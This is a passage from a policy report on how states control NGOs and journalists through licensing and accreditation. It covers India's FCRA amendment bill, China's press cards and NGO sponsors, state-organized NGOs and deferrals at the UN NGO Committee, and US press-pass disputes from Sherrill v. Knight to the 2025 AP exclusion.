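Under the bill, an organization could lose its property without being found to have done anything wrong. Sriram gives the example of a hospital built with foreign grants that has run on Indian money for years and let its certificate lapse. The hospital could pass to the Authority, which could sell it. A village library built with two million rupees in foreign grants might need 400,000 a year to run. If its foreign income only covers those costs, it spends 800,000 rupees over two years, which is below the new threshold for renewal. It would then lose its building as well as its certificate.

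Nipun Saxena, another Supreme Court lawyer, calls the expiry clause a "pocket veto" because officials could end an NGO's certificate by not answering its application, even if it applied on time. Georgian officials can also block a grant by not answering, but an Indian NGO would risk losing its clinic or school as well. ICNL expects foreign donors to stop paying for buildings and fund programmes and staff instead.

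The government argues that the absence of a clear procedure for such property has caused "administrative uncertainty and scope for misuse". Nityanand Rai, the junior home minister, said the truly dangerous people were those who used foreign money for personal gain or forced conversion. Some parts of the bill would help NGOs. It would cut the maximum prison term for breaking the Act from five years to one and require the central government's approval before any investigation. Dharminder Singh Kaleka, a policy consultant, told ThePrint that the approval requirement would shield legitimate organizations from overreach. ICNL fears it would let the central government decide whose alleged offences go uninvestigated.

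Home Minister Amit Shah has assured Catholic bishops that the bill would not target Christian institutions or apply retrospectively. But Prasanna S. sees nothing in the text that would exempt organizations whose certificates the government has already cancelled. Unless parliament writes Shah's assurance into the law, thousands of organizations with lapsed certificates could also be left unsure whether it applies to them.

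Opposition parties protested on 1 April, and the government put the bill on hold (Narayan, *A Renewed Push for Stringent Funding Restrictions on NGOs*, 2026). On 12 August both houses referred it to a joint committee of 31 members. Christian groups asked the committee to have the bill withdrawn, while organizations linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist movement, wanted it stronger. By November the committee was considering changes (Nair, *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session*, 2026).

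P. Wilson, an opposition member of the upper house, complained that many organizations had received no acknowledgement of their submissions to the committee and no chance to testify, according to Amar Ujala, a Hindi newspaper. The committee's chair, Sanjay Jaiswal of the ruling party, rejected a separate claim that he had withheld records of its meetings, and accused the opposition of trying to cause delay.

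As of 4 December 2026, parliament had not passed the bill. The committee was due to report during the winter session of 21 to 30 December, and the government was likely to take up the bill then, according to Republic World's *Parliament's Winter Session From December 21 To 30* (2026). The June rules were already in force.

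## China: press cards and officially sponsored NGOs

Unlike India's certificates, which control where an NGO's money may come from, China's press card controls who may report at all. It is a licence in the sense of the Costa Rican case, because the rules make it the only document that allows a journalist at a mainland outlet to gather news lawfully. Few journalists lose their cards, because most of the selection happens before anyone applies for one. Foreign correspondents instead need a visa, which the government can limit to a short period. NGOs need an official sponsor.

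### Who can get a card

Press cards existed before 1989, but the government began to manage them in detail that year, according to Yamamoto Kenji, a Japanese scholar of Chinese media law. An April notice ordered outlets to have their cards checked and reissued, because some outlets were handing them out carelessly. The Tiananmen protests interrupted this process. Many journalists had marched for press freedom, and the regulator waited until it had dealt with their re-registration before issuing a second notice in September 1990.

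The authorities introduced a single national card in January 2004, with a central database that also recorded whose credentials had expired or been revoked. A year later they had issued 146,541, according to CECC's *Chinese Media Highlights Licensing Scheme for Reporters*. (CECC is the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there.)

The General Administration of Press and Publication's *Measures for Administration of News Reporter Cards* (2009) set out the main rules. Journalists cannot apply for themselves. The procedure, with the examination that regulators have since added, works like this:

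1. A news organization hires the journalist. It must be a domestic newspaper, news magazine, news agency, broadcaster or newsreel studio that the state has approved.
2. The journalist passes the examination, which requires the employer's written consent.
3. The employer sends in the journalist's identity card, diploma, qualification certificate and employment contract.
4. The body that supervises the outlet checks the application. Local outlets then go through the provincial press authority, and the national regulator gives the final approval.

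Freelancers, stringers and outside contributors cannot get a press card, and neither can staff of university newspapers or anyone with a criminal conviction. New employees who do not have a card yet may report only alongside a colleague who does. Organizers of major events may issue temporary passes only to card holders. An outlet that sends out an employee without a card risks a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, and the regulator can stop issuing cards to it. Outsiders who pose as journalists face the same maximum fine.

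The rule about approved outlets excluded most of the internet. In 2010 an official at the regulator said that commercial websites were not news organizations and could lawfully only repost others' work, not do their own reporting. Regulators provided for press cards at news websites in a 2014 notice, available in English as DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Approving and Issuing Journalist Credentials in News Websites* (2014). At the end of 2017 these sites employed only 1,406 of the country's 231,564 card holders, according to Xinhua's *China had 231,564 journalists at the end of 2017* (2018).

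### The examination and the yearly check

Broadcast journalists have faced a political qualification test since 2005. CECC's *Chinese Government To Introduce Qualification Exam for Journalists in 2010* (2010) reports that Li Dongdong, deputy director of the regulator, announced such a test for all new journalists in 2010 and said nobody could pass without learning the history of Communist Party journalism and the Marxist view of news.

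Later tests put more weight on Xi Jinping, the party leader. *China*, by the International Federation of Journalists, a union body, describes plans for a test through a smartphone app that spreads his ideas, with a pass mark of 80 out of 120 and one retake allowed. Journalists had to pass a test on Xi's thought to receive the new press cards of 2020. *China's Shiny New Press Card Means Total State Control of Media*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, gives two of the questions. One asked what comes first in news and public opinion work, and the correct answer was the leadership of the party. The other asked what the internet is for, and the expected answer was a new space in which the party can build consensus.

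In December 2022 the regulator ordered a unified national examination, starting the following July. Journalists who already had press cards also had to take it and would lose their cards if they failed, according to RFA's *China forces journalists to take exam to demonstrate loyalty, political correctness*.

The Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *关于北京地区2026年度新闻记者职业资格考试工作的通知* (2026) sets out the rules for that year's journalist qualification exam in the capital. The bureau scheduled two three-hour papers for 24 October, one on basic knowledge of journalism and one on reporting and editing. Candidates have two consecutive years to pass both. To register, they had to support the party's leadership, study and spread Xi's thought, and keep to the "correct" political direction. They also had to upload their employer's approval, which the city's press bureau then reviewed.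 People still serving a party disciplinary penalty could not register, nor could anyone on the regulator's list of journalists with bad records.

A card lasts five years but is valid only with a sticker from the latest annual check. The outlet first inspects its own staff, its supervising body reviews the results, and the press authority makes the decision. If an outlet skips the check, all its journalists lose their cards.

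Press card checks cover more than whether the holder still works as a reporter. The check for 2020 asked whether journalists had opened accounts in their professional capacity on Weibo or WeChat, the main social media platforms, without permission, according to the China Media Project (2021), a research group that follows Chinese media. It also covered extortion, paid-for news, outside jobs and attendance at required training. Since 2014 journalists have had to sign a secrecy agreement before they can be hired or renew their cards. The same rules bar them from passing information from their work to other media or writing columns for foreign ones, according to the introduction to the text by Human Rights in China, an advocacy group.

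### How many cards, and how many suspensions

Most figures for press card holders come from the state-run All-China Journalists Association. The latest, from October 2024, appears in Xinhua's *China's news industry enters era of digital, intelligent integration* (2024).

| Date | Card holders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 146,541 | CECC |
| 2014 | 258,000 | China Media Project (2022) |
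| End of 2017 | 231,564 | Xinhua |
| October 2020 | more than 205,000 new cards | RFA |
| December 2021 | 194,263 | RFA |
| October 2024 | more than 230,000 | Xinhua |

The number of press card holders fell by a quarter between 2014 and 2021. The China Media Project attributes this to the collapse of print advertising, the closure of many city newspapers, and a policy of producing news in shared local centres that need fewer reporters, so it was probably not a purge. The number of holders under 30 fell from 40,000 to 14,000 over the same years.

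The 2023 examination did not lead to the mass removal that one former journalist predicted to RFA, since the number of press cards was about 18% higher in October 2024 than in December 2021. It may still have changed who holds the cards.

The best enforcement figures come from a check that the regulator completed in spring 2022, covering 3,676 news organizations and 180,075 journalists. The regulator suspended 24 of the organizations and 353 of the journalists, about one in 510, for suspected violations (China Media Project, 2022). RFA writes that the 353 were stripped of their credentials, which would be more serious than a suspension, and that "only" 180,075 of the 194,263 card holders passed. The remaining 14,000 did not necessarily fail, because the two numbers come from different counts and some of those people may have left journalism or received their cards too recently to need a check.

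### Why so few journalists lose their cards

Given the rules, a suspension rate of 0.2% more likely means that people the regulator would suspend rarely get far enough to be suspended than that the regulator is lenient.

A newspaper may decide not to hire a graduate as a reporter if she has written critical posts about her city's government. If it does hire her, it may not approve her for the examination, or it may leave her name off its next application for press cards. RFA reports that cards also come with an annual quota, which would give an editor an ordinary excuse. None of these decisions would count as a suspension, and she would not receive an official refusal that she could challenge. The 2009 Measures contain no appeal procedure in any case.

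News outlets must screen their staff, may not hire people with bad records, and face a fine if they screen badly. The regulator can also recommend that an outlet's supervisors punish its managers. According to CECC, every news publisher must have a government or party sponsor, and the government can close the publisher at any time.

Dismissing a journalist also takes away their press card, without the regulator having to revoke it. A journalist who leaves an outlet, or moves to a post there that does not involve reporting or editing, must return the card, and the outlet must have it cancelled immediately. They can work as a journalist again only after another approved outlet has hired them and applied for a new card. In 2010 the *Economic Observer* and 12 other newspapers published a joint editorial calling for reform of household registration, which ties Chinese people's access to services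 to their home district. Zhang Hong, an editor who had helped to write it, reportedly lost his position.

The regulator can still revoke the cards of journalists who get through all this. These journalists then cannot reapply for five years, or ever if they have a criminal conviction. Outlets must also publish the names of staff for whom they want cards. In October 2025, 海峡都市报 (2025), a newspaper in Fujian province, printed eight such names with a telephone number at the provincial regulator for complaints.

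The system used to be less thorough. Cheng Yizhong, who helped found two of China's boldest newspapers, told RFA that he had worked in the media for decades without a government press card or a class in Marxism. Employers then evidently did not screen everyone, and the law had no effect where they ignored it.

### Reporting without a card

In 2007 police in Nanjing accused Sun Lin of working for an illegal news organization and reporting without an official press card. Under the name Jie Mu, he wrote about property disputes and other sensitive subjects for Boxun, a US-based news website. He had also reported that Boxun could not get accreditation for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Officials had already warned him to stop, according to CECC's *China Requires Journalists To Obtain New Press Cards To Practice Profession* (2009). Sun could not have obtained a card because no approved Chinese outlet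 employed him, so he could have obeyed the law only by giving up reporting.

Police can also act against independent journalists without mentioning the card. On 2 February 2026 the authorities in Chengdu announced the detention of Liu Hu, known for exposing official misconduct, and his collaborator Wu Yingjiao. The two had published a report alleging corruption by a local official (Sobhan, *China*, 2026). They were suspected of false accusation and illegal business operations (Caixin Global, 2026). Police released them on bail twelve days later and said the investigation was continuing (AFP, *Chinese investigative journalist released on bail*, 2026).

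Journalists whom Belarus punished for working without accreditation took their cases to the UN Human Rights Committee. Chinese journalists have not had that option, because China has signed but not ratified the Covenant that the Committee oversees.

### Fake reporters and professional standards

Chinese officials defend the card as protection against fraud. People who pretend to be journalists do threaten companies with bad publicity and demand money to keep quiet. In 2009 Liu Binjie, the head of the regulator, said a spate of such cases had damaged "commercial and social stability". With a national register, a factory owner visited by a supposed reporter can look up the name. The new cards that year also carried an instruction for governments at all levels to assist the holder.

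The register probably helps against impostors, but it does much less against corrupt reporters at approved outlets. In 2002, before the national card existed, the journalist Liu Chang found that eleven reporters had taken cash and gold nuggets to conceal an explosion that killed 37 workers. Four worked for Xinhua, the official news agency, and the mine bosses gave those four special treatment. The China Media Project argues that journalists at official outlets often commit such abuses because their connection to the state gives them influence.

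The promised protection is also weak. In March 2010 the governor of Hubei province reportedly berated a reporter who said she was from the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, took her audio recorder, and told her he would go to her editor.

Even if the card worked well against fraud, preventing fraud would justify a public list of employed journalists and prosecutions for extortion, but would not explain why a reporter must support the party's leadership or why someone without an approved employer cannot report at all.

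### Foreign correspondents

The press-card rules exempt foreign outlets. Their staff work under the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on News Coverage* (2018), whose stated purpose is to facilitate reporting and promote international exchange. Correspondents based in mainland China also need a resident journalist visa, normally valid for a year. The government can issue shorter visas to make correspondents reapply more often without formally punishing them.

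In early 2020 at least 12 foreign correspondents in China had credentials valid for six months or less, more than twice as many as the year before, and two had visas for a single month. These figures come from the annual report of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China (FCCC), which also counted nine journalists whom China had forced out since 2013 by expelling them or not renewing their visas, according to an AFP report in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. Later in March 2020, China expelled more than a dozen American journalists from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, after Washington limited the number of Chinese citizens who could work for Chinese state media in the United States.

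The FCCC's *Media Freedoms Report 2024* (2025) found that officials were processing visas faster, but a quarter of foreign bureaus were still short of staff. The share of respondents reporting police obstruction fell from 54% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. However, the *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026) found that 64% had been obstructed by police or other officials, and 77% had had sources decline interviews because they were not allowed to speak to foreign media. Almost half said that more subjects had become sensitive, including the economy and demographics, which foreign businesses follow closely. The 2025 survey had only 89 responses, and correspondents with bad experiences may have been likelier to answer.

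People without the protection of a foreign passport also face pressure. Four in ten respondents said their Chinese colleagues had been harassed or intimidated, and almost a third said sources had been questioned or faced other consequences.

The club then reported that conditions worsened from February 2026, with short detentions, visa revocations and exclusion from official events. It said these followed critical reporting by major media companies and individual correspondents, but did not name them (FCCC 2026). According to The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, the club also criticized newsrooms for keeping quiet about cases that the foreign press in China knew well. Editors have an obvious reason to keep quiet if they want their next visa applications approved.

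One of the cases became public on 29 May, when *The New York Times* disclosed that China had expelled its correspondent Vivian Wang in February. Chinese officials had told the newspaper they expelled her because Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had appeared at its DealBook conference in New York in December, according to *China urges US to protect rights of Chinese journalists amid media dispute* (ul Khaliq, 2026). Wang, who had worked in China since 2020, had no part in the event, as *AAJA condemns China expulsion of NY Times reporter Vivian Wang* (General, 2026) also notes.

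Once the case was public, the foreign ministry gave a different reason. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said there was "conclusive evidence" that the reporter had used deception in her work, in violation of the State Council's regulations, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *NYT reporter's residence permit revoked over deceptive reporting activities, says FM spokesperson* (2026). He said she had conducted interviews under false pretences, according to bluewin's *After expulsion from China*, but the reports of his remarks do not identify any interview. In the same answer he demanded that the New York Times correct its "mistakes" over Taiwan. If the officials' first explanation was true, China punished a correspondent for an editorial decision made in New York, and no rule about how she gathered news could justify that.

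The United States responded by revoking the visa of a Xinhua journalist. China says it has eased entry for many American journalists while Washington has rarely approved Chinese applications. In July 2026 the US government cut visas for foreign journalists in general from up to five years to a fixed eight months, according to PBS. Reporters Without Borders objected that constant renewals would make journalists avoid angering the administration, much as the FCCC had said about China. Lin called the American rule discriminatory, said it broke a 2021 media agreement between the two countries, and reserved the right to retaliate, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026).

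Hong Kong, which has its own immigration system, has begun to refuse visas as well. In August 2025 it declined to renew the visa of Rebecca Choong Wilkins, a Bloomberg reporter, and gave no explanation. She was the tenth journalist the territory had targeted this way since the National Security Law of 2020, according to RSF's *Hong Kong* (2025).

### NGOs and their sponsors

Like reporters, Chinese NGOs need an institution answerable to the state to vouch for them. Under the State Council's 1998 regulations on social organizations, a government department or government-authorized body must agree to act as a group's "professional supervisory unit", or sponsor, before the civil affairs authorities can approve its registration. The sponsor supervises the group's work and reviews its annual report before those authorities see it.

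Departments have no duty to sponsor anyone, and a department that does becomes responsible for whatever the group does later. A group that wants to help workers sue over unpaid wages might have to ask the local labour department to sponsor it, though its work would expose that department's own failures. The authorities can also refuse registration if a similar organization already exists in the area and they see no need for another, so an official association can keep out an independent one. Since 2013 the government has allowed some trade, science, charity and community groups to register without a sponsor, but not political, legal or religious ones.

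Foreign NGOs came under a separate law on 1 January 2017. Until then many had worked in China as companies or without any registration. The law made the Ministry of Public Security and the provincial police responsible for them and left them two lawful ways to work:

- A foreign NGO can open a *representative office*. It needs an official sponsor, registration with the police, and at least two years of activity abroad. Each year it must submit its plans for the next to the sponsor and then file them with the police.
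- It can carry out a *temporary activity* of up to a year through a Chinese partner, such as a state body or a registered social organization, which files the details with the police.

The law allows foreign NGOs to work in fields such as the economy, education, science, health, sport, environmental protection and disaster relief. It bans them from engaging in or funding political activities, a term it does not define, and from endangering national unity or security. A foreign charity that trains rural doctors can therefore seek sponsorship from the health administration. One that wants to document deaths in police custody would need to find a department willing to sponsor it and then get the police to approve its registration.

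The law gives foreign NGOs a legal status that many had lacked, and officials present it as a way to regulate them, protect their lawful rights and guard against threats to national security. It also lets the police question their staff, enter their offices, copy or seal their files and check their bank accounts. The law restricts Chinese groups too, since nobody in mainland China may accept money from a foreign NGO that has neither registered an office nor filed a temporary activity. Georgia's grants law requires approval for each payment, while in China the donor also needs official permission to operate there, and its Chinese recipient normally depends on a sponsor of its own.

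## Government-organized NGOs and the UN committee that accredits NGOs

An authority that controls access can give places to its supporters as well as refuse them to its critics. At the United Nations, groups tied to the Chinese state or the Communist Party take up seats and speaking slots meant for independent NGOs. A committee of 19 governments recommends which NGOs get access, and any member can hold up an application for years by asking questions.

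### How states get loyal groups

A government can fund existing NGOs or set up its own. The Russian government funds NGOs through presidential grants, which have gone largely to groups loyal to it. A group that needs another grant next year can infer whom not to criticize without being told.

Chinese party bodies also set up associations. Viana David (2025), in *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations*, a report for the rights group ISHR, gives the example of the Chinese Association for International Understanding, which the party's International Liaison Department founded in 1981. The China Society for Human Rights Studies, which calls itself the country's largest NGO devoted to promoting human rights, has less direct ties. Its president used to head the government of Tibet, and it gets money from a foundation whose constitution names the party's propaganda department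 as its "competent authority".

Officials also help these groups reach the UN. The foreign ministry said in 2020 that it had supported and guided Chinese NGOs to "go global" there. Since 2021, provincial and city governments have run seminars and online tutorials on how to apply for consultative status, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). This accreditation lets an NGO attend and speak at many UN meetings. By April 2025, 106 organizations listed under China had it, half of them since 2018.

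### How to recognize a GONGO

Every NGO that registers in China has an official supervisor, so supervision alone cannot separate a government-organized NGO, or GONGO, from an independent one. In its 2025 investigation *China Targets*, which it carried out with 42 media partners, ICIJ counted an organization as a GONGO if it met at least one of three criteria:

- *Funding.* More than half of its yearly income came from the Chinese state after it had gained UN status.
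- *Staff.* A current government or party official held a leading post in it, such as director or secretary.
- *Positions.* It made pro-China statements at the UN.

Reporters read financial statements and looked up the leaders' biographies on party websites. They compared the Chinese and English versions of the groups' sites, which sometimes differed on who ran the groups, and searched archived pages for details that had since disappeared. To judge the groups' positions, they classified hundreds of statements as praising China, criticizing China, criticizing others, or neutral.

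Of the 106 organizations, 59 met at least one criterion and 28 met at least two. Officials held leading posts in 46, and 10 got most of their money from the state. The criterion about positions is the weakest, because an independent group may simply agree with its government. But without it, between 46 and 56 organizations would still have met at least one criterion.

Viana David concludes that "nearly all" of the 106 appear to be GONGOs. He looks for effective state control and a record of supporting the state's positions without ever criticizing it. His evidence of control includes retired officials in leading posts and statutes that accept the party's leadership or set up a party branch, but ICIJ did not consider either kind of evidence sufficient. The difference matters because ICIJ found that 53 organizations publicly pledge loyalty to the party, while only 12 let it intervene in their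 decisions. The pledge may be little more than a requirement for existing in China. The UN database also lists groups from Taiwan under "China", and if his 106 include them, "nearly all" is probably too high.

Neither investigation found any statement by these groups at the Human Rights Council between 2018 and 2024 that criticized China. This is strong evidence of what they contribute there but weaker evidence of who controls them, because an independent Chinese group whose sponsor could withdraw its support would also have reason to keep quiet.

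Viana David deliberately offers no general definition of a government-organized NGO (GONGO). To define one, the UN would have to define a genuine NGO, and governments could then use that definition to exclude groups they dislike.

### How an application moves

Consultative status rests on Article 71 of the UN Charter and a 1996 resolution of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN's main body for economic and social matters. An NGO can send reports to UN human rights experts without it, but needs it to get a UN pass, speak at the Human Rights Council in Geneva or hold an event on the premises. An application goes through these stages:

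1. The NGO submits its charter, registration certificate and latest accounts. It also fills in a questionnaire about its government funding and any officials on its board.
2. UN staff in the NGO Branch screen the file.
3. The Committee on NGOs considers it at one of two sessions a year in New York. ECOSOC elects the committee's 19 member states for four years, with a fixed number of seats for each region.
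4. The committee recommends status, refuses it, closes the application because the NGO has stopped answering, or defers it to the next session.
5. ECOSOC makes the final decision and usually follows the recommendation.

Committee members rarely refuse an application outright because it is easier to delay it with questions. If a member asks the applicant a question during a session, the application is automatically postponed to the next session. The member does not have to object openly, win a vote or explain why the answer matters. When the NGO replies, the same member can ask something else.

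Between 2020 and 2024 the committee considered 5,332 applications and deferred 2,977, with an NGO counted again each time it came back. China's questions accounted for 566 of the deferrals, more than any other member's, according to Viana David. Some of the questions had little to do with the applicant's work. China held up a Pakistani anti-poverty institute because its website still did not call Taiwan a province of China, and held up the Colombian Association of Psychologists for the same omission in articles it had posted online. Governments also seem to do each other favours. China has questioned groups that monitor North Korea, Sri Lanka and Venezuela, and Cuba repeatedly deferred Justice Centre, a human rights organization from Hong Kong.

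Western members also use questions to delay applications. The United States asked Chinese applicants 78 questions over the same five years, and at the January 2025 session it and China together asked 45% of the questions that led to deferrals. Some Western questions were more relevant to the accreditation rules, as when the United Kingdom asked groups affiliated with Chinese ministries how they could be non-governmental. But a question can defer an application whether or not it is relevant to the rules.

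### The Dalit network's fifteen years

The International Dalit Solidarity Network (IDSN), based in Denmark, campaigns against caste discrimination, including discrimination against Dalits, the group the caste system ranks lowest. It applied for consultative status in May 2007. The committee first considered the application in January 2008 and deferred it at that session and every later one for almost fifteen years.

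India had asked 64 written questions by October 2014 and 83 by May 2018, according to IDSN (2018). The final total was 105. IDSN (2021) says that the network answered all of them on time, that many repeated earlier ones, and that nobody ever raised a technical or procedural objection to its application. This is the network's own account, but UN officials supported it. In 2014 Maina Kiai, the UN's independent expert on freedom of assembly and association, called the blocking "clearly unacceptable, wrong and unfair". Four years later Andrew Gilmour, the Assistant Secretary-General for Human Rights, said repeated deferrals amounted to a rejection in practice, but neither official could make the committee decide.

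At the September 2022 session, India asked how the network chose its "NGO ambassadors" and what they did. It defended its questions as due diligence, according to Free Press Journal's *UN ECOSOC*. Due diligence could justify a first round of questions, and perhaps a second, but not repeating questions the network had already answered.

The United States then asked the committee to vote on nine long-deferred groups, including the Dalit network, and lost the vote. It took the same nine to ECOSOC, the only available appeal, where more members favour access for NGOs. On 7 December 2022 ECOSOC admitted them all by 24 votes to 17, with 12 abstentions (United Nations, 2022). One of the nine, the Bahrain Center for Human Rights, documents abuses by a government that then sat on the committee. ECOSOC overruled the committee again in July 2023, admitting seven more groups.

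These two votes let in 16 organizations while hundreds of others were still waiting. ISHR's *UN finally grants access to Dalit rights organisation* (2022) calls the nine "only the tip of the iceberg". An NGO cannot appeal to ECOSOC directly. A member state has to take up its case and win a majority.

### What the Chinese groups did in Geneva

Chinese groups that Viana David regards as GONGOs registered to speak at the Human Rights Council 13 times in 2018 and 289 times in 2024. They spoke 5 times in 2018 and 82 times in 2024, when they gave about one in 25 NGO statements. They concentrate on the debates that matter most to Beijing. In June 2024, Chinese GONGOs took five of the ten NGO speaking slots when the Council adopted the results of its review of China's human rights record. One speaker, representing the Beijing Crafts Council and the China Ethnic Minority Association, praised the government's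 support for ethnic handicrafts.

GONGO representatives also took most of the NGO seats when the Council held the review itself, on 23 January 2024. As a result, most of the activists who had come to Geneva to attend could not get in, even after queuing for more than an hour. Several activists who did get inside the building said that people with NGO passes photographed them. Sophie Richardson, formerly the China director of Human Rights Watch, said that a man next to her photographed her laptop screen and then her face.

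Some activists now avoid UN premises because they fear for relatives in China or Hong Kong. In March 2024 fifteen of them arranged a secret meeting with Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, at ISHR's office nearby. Shortly before he was due, four people who said they were from the "Guangdong Human Rights Association" came to the door and asked about a meeting. Two Uyghur activists who had stepped outside said that someone in a van then appeared to photograph them.

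ISHR later identified one of the visitors as Zhou Lulu, a party branch secretary at Guangzhou University, who had addressed the Council that month for the China Society for Human Rights Studies. Zhou told ICIJ she could not remember whether she had gone there. The society said it was "simply an academic institution". The UN human rights office raised the incident with the Chinese government but left it out of the Secretary-General's annual report on reprisals, saying the information did not fully meet the criteria.

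The groups may achieve little as propaganda. A Western diplomat told Viana David that their statements were so openly pro-government that it was hard to imagine anyone believing them. A diplomat from a developing country warned against overstating their impact, since the state's control was so obvious. The greater harm is probably to the people they displace or frighten away, and it occurs whether or not anyone believes the groups.

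### The case for letting them in

State-linked groups do useful work. Viana David accepts that inside China they sometimes play much the same role as NGOs elsewhere, delivering services, reaching local people and passing on their demands in terms officials will accept. At the Council, some speak about policy on children and disabled people. A disabled person in a small Chinese city may get more practical help from an official association than from any independent group, and the association may know things about her life that diplomats in Geneva should hear.

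Some groups outside China also depend on a government. A European aid charity that got most of its budget from its own foreign ministry would meet ICIJ's funding criterion. In February 2024, twelve states from a bloc that includes China, Russia and Cuba argued in a UN paper that wealthy NGOs serve their donors' geopolitical interests and that poorer ones cannot get to the UN. Fifty-eight states and the European Union rejected the paper's claim that NGOs are tools of rich countries, but Viana David agrees that unequal access is a problem.

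The UN human rights office raised a more practical objection. It told ICIJ that it cannot start sorting "authentic" NGOs from others because the distinction would be unworkable and open to abuse. This is a serious worry, given how governments on the committee treat applicants.

These arguments support letting state-linked groups speak, but not letting them pass as independent when there are only ten speaking slots. Applicants already have to declare their government funding and the officials on their boards, and the UN could show those answers beside a speaker's name without ruling on which groups are authentic. To avoid the faults of the Russian label, this one would have to apply to groups from every country and record facts rather than suspicions.

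### Disputes in 2026

Until 2026 the fight was mainly over which NGOs got consultative status. In January 2026 Algeria moved against two that already had it. It accused Il Cenacolo, an Italian group, of making politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council and of not being on Italy's register of NGOs. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group concerned with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, of selling UN passes.

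Selling passes would be a good reason to withdraw status, but the committee had little time to find out whether it had happened. It voted four days after Algeria first raised the matter, on the day CIRAC's reply arrived in French and before anyone had translated it. The committee voted eleven to four, with one abstention, to recommend revoking Il Cenacolo's status and suspending CIRAC's for a year, according to ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026). ECOSOC was due to decide on both in June. The committee took less than a week to recommend removing a group, but had spent almost fifteen years failing to admit the Dalit network.

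The United States, which had brought both successful appeals to ECOSOC, was absent from the vote and asked no questions at that session. If it stays passive, deferred groups will need another government to take up their cases.

In March the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs and 125 other organizations asked the UN for a faster, fairer and more transparent process, according to VNGOC's *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026). The next session went worse for groups already waiting, as the figures in ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026) make clear:

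| Session in 2026 | New applications approved | Deferred applications approved |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 148 of 237 (62%) | 66 of 381 (17%) |
| Resumed session | 71 of 102 (70%) | 19 of 361 (5%) |

Most new applicants are approved at once, but those that are deferred can wait many years. A deferred group with a 17% chance of approval at each session would wait about three years on average, and one with a 5% chance would wait about ten. Real chances vary widely because members repeatedly question the same groups. The committee also closed 49 applications from NGOs that had stopped replying. ISHR notes that two of them had answered questions for more than eight years before giving up.

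In April ECOSOC elected the committee for 2027 to 2030. Only 20 states stood for 19 seats, and 13 of the winners severely restrict civil society at home, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, published by an international alliance of civil society groups that rates countries on such restrictions. China, India and Nicaragua kept their seats, so governments that control NGOs at home through sponsorship, licensing and closure will continue to judge NGOs from other countries. The only contested race was in Eastern Europe, where Estonia and Ukraine beat Belarus. Competition could therefore improve the committee, but most regions agree beforehand to put forward only as many candidates as they have seats.

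Reform has been slow because members that would lose power can resist it. In 2024 the United Kingdom and Costa Rica got ECOSOC to set up a working group on the committee's methods, but India negotiated the removal of wording that would have let NGOs take part online. Applicants still have to travel to New York to answer questions in person, and in February 2026 the committee adjourned early and cancelled the question session. A UN funding shortage is also shrinking the NGO Branch.

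Maithili Pai of ISHR told CIVICUS Lens that the committee should limit its questions to the criteria in the 1996 resolution, which would rule out most disputes about website wording. Viana David wants a deadline for the committee's decisions, so that a member could no longer block a group without a vote.

Pai's more ambitious idea is to let UN staff or an independent panel of experts decide. Staff have no committee seats to bargain with, but they too can be cautious about powerful governments. In 2019 the World Uyghur Congress applied for consultative status. The NGO Branch told the group in a private letter that it promoted an independent state on Chinese territory and that this was contrary to the UN Charter. The committee never considered the application. Giving staff the decision would help only if they had to publish their reasons and applicants could appeal without first finding a government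 to sponsor them.

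## United States: press credentials at the White House and the Pentagon

Nobody in the United States needs a licence to report, and judges can order a president's staff to give back a press pass. Since 2025 the Trump administration has shut news organizations out of the White House over what they published, and out of the Pentagon after they refused to accept new rules. Trial judges ruled against the administration in all three main disputes. The outlets still spent much of that time without the access they had sued for, because appeal judges suspended several of the orders and officials responded to others by rewriting the rules.

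### A refused pass in 1966

Robert Sherrill, Washington correspondent for *The Nation*, already had credentials for the House and Senate press galleries when he applied for a White House pass in 1966. He did not get one because the Secret Service, which guards the president, objected. When he asked why, its staff said they could not tell him. According to the federal appeals court's judgment in *Sherrill v. Knight* (D.C. Circuit, 1977), he received nothing in writing for more than five years. The letter that finally came cited "reasons of security".

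A few months later, a Treasury official refused Sherrill's request for the Service's documents but mentioned that Sherrill had been arrested and fined for an assault in Florida. The victim was the governor's press secretary. Sherrill learned only by suing that the Service had also relied on an older assault charge in Texas and on a claim by the Florida governor's press secretary that he was "mentally unbalanced". The assaults might have justified denying him a press pass, but nobody had given him a chance to explain them, and the claim about his mental state came from the same office as his victim.

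The judges accepted that the White House does not have to admit the press at all, and that a president may give interviews to whomever he likes. But the White House had opened its press rooms to all genuine Washington correspondents, so it could not exclude one of them arbitrarily or without a compelling reason. Protecting the president's life is such a reason. "Reasons of security" was too vague a way of putting it, because neither the applicant nor a judge could tell what it covered. The court therefore required the government to do four things:

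1. Publish the standard it actually applies. For the Secret Service, this is whether the applicant is a potential physical danger to the president or his family.
2. Tell a journalist it means to refuse which facts it is relying on.
3. Let the journalist answer.
4. Give its final decision in writing, with reasons.

The judges did not order the White House to give Sherrill a pass, and they expected courts to defer to the Secret Service's judgment of who is dangerous. The duties the court imposed are modest, but a government on the UN's NGO committee can delay an applicant for years without meeting any of them.

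*Sherrill* still governs White House passes. In 2018 Judge Timothy Kelly ordered the White House to restore CNN correspondent Jim Acosta's access. The appeals court relied on *Sherrill* again in *Karem v. Trump*. In that case, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal group that supports journalists, argued that the White House cannot suspend a pass without published rules.

### The Gulf of Mexico

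On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be called the Gulf of America. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow, reported the change but kept the old name. On 11 February the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told the AP it could not enter the Oval Office or join the press pool until it revised the stylebook.

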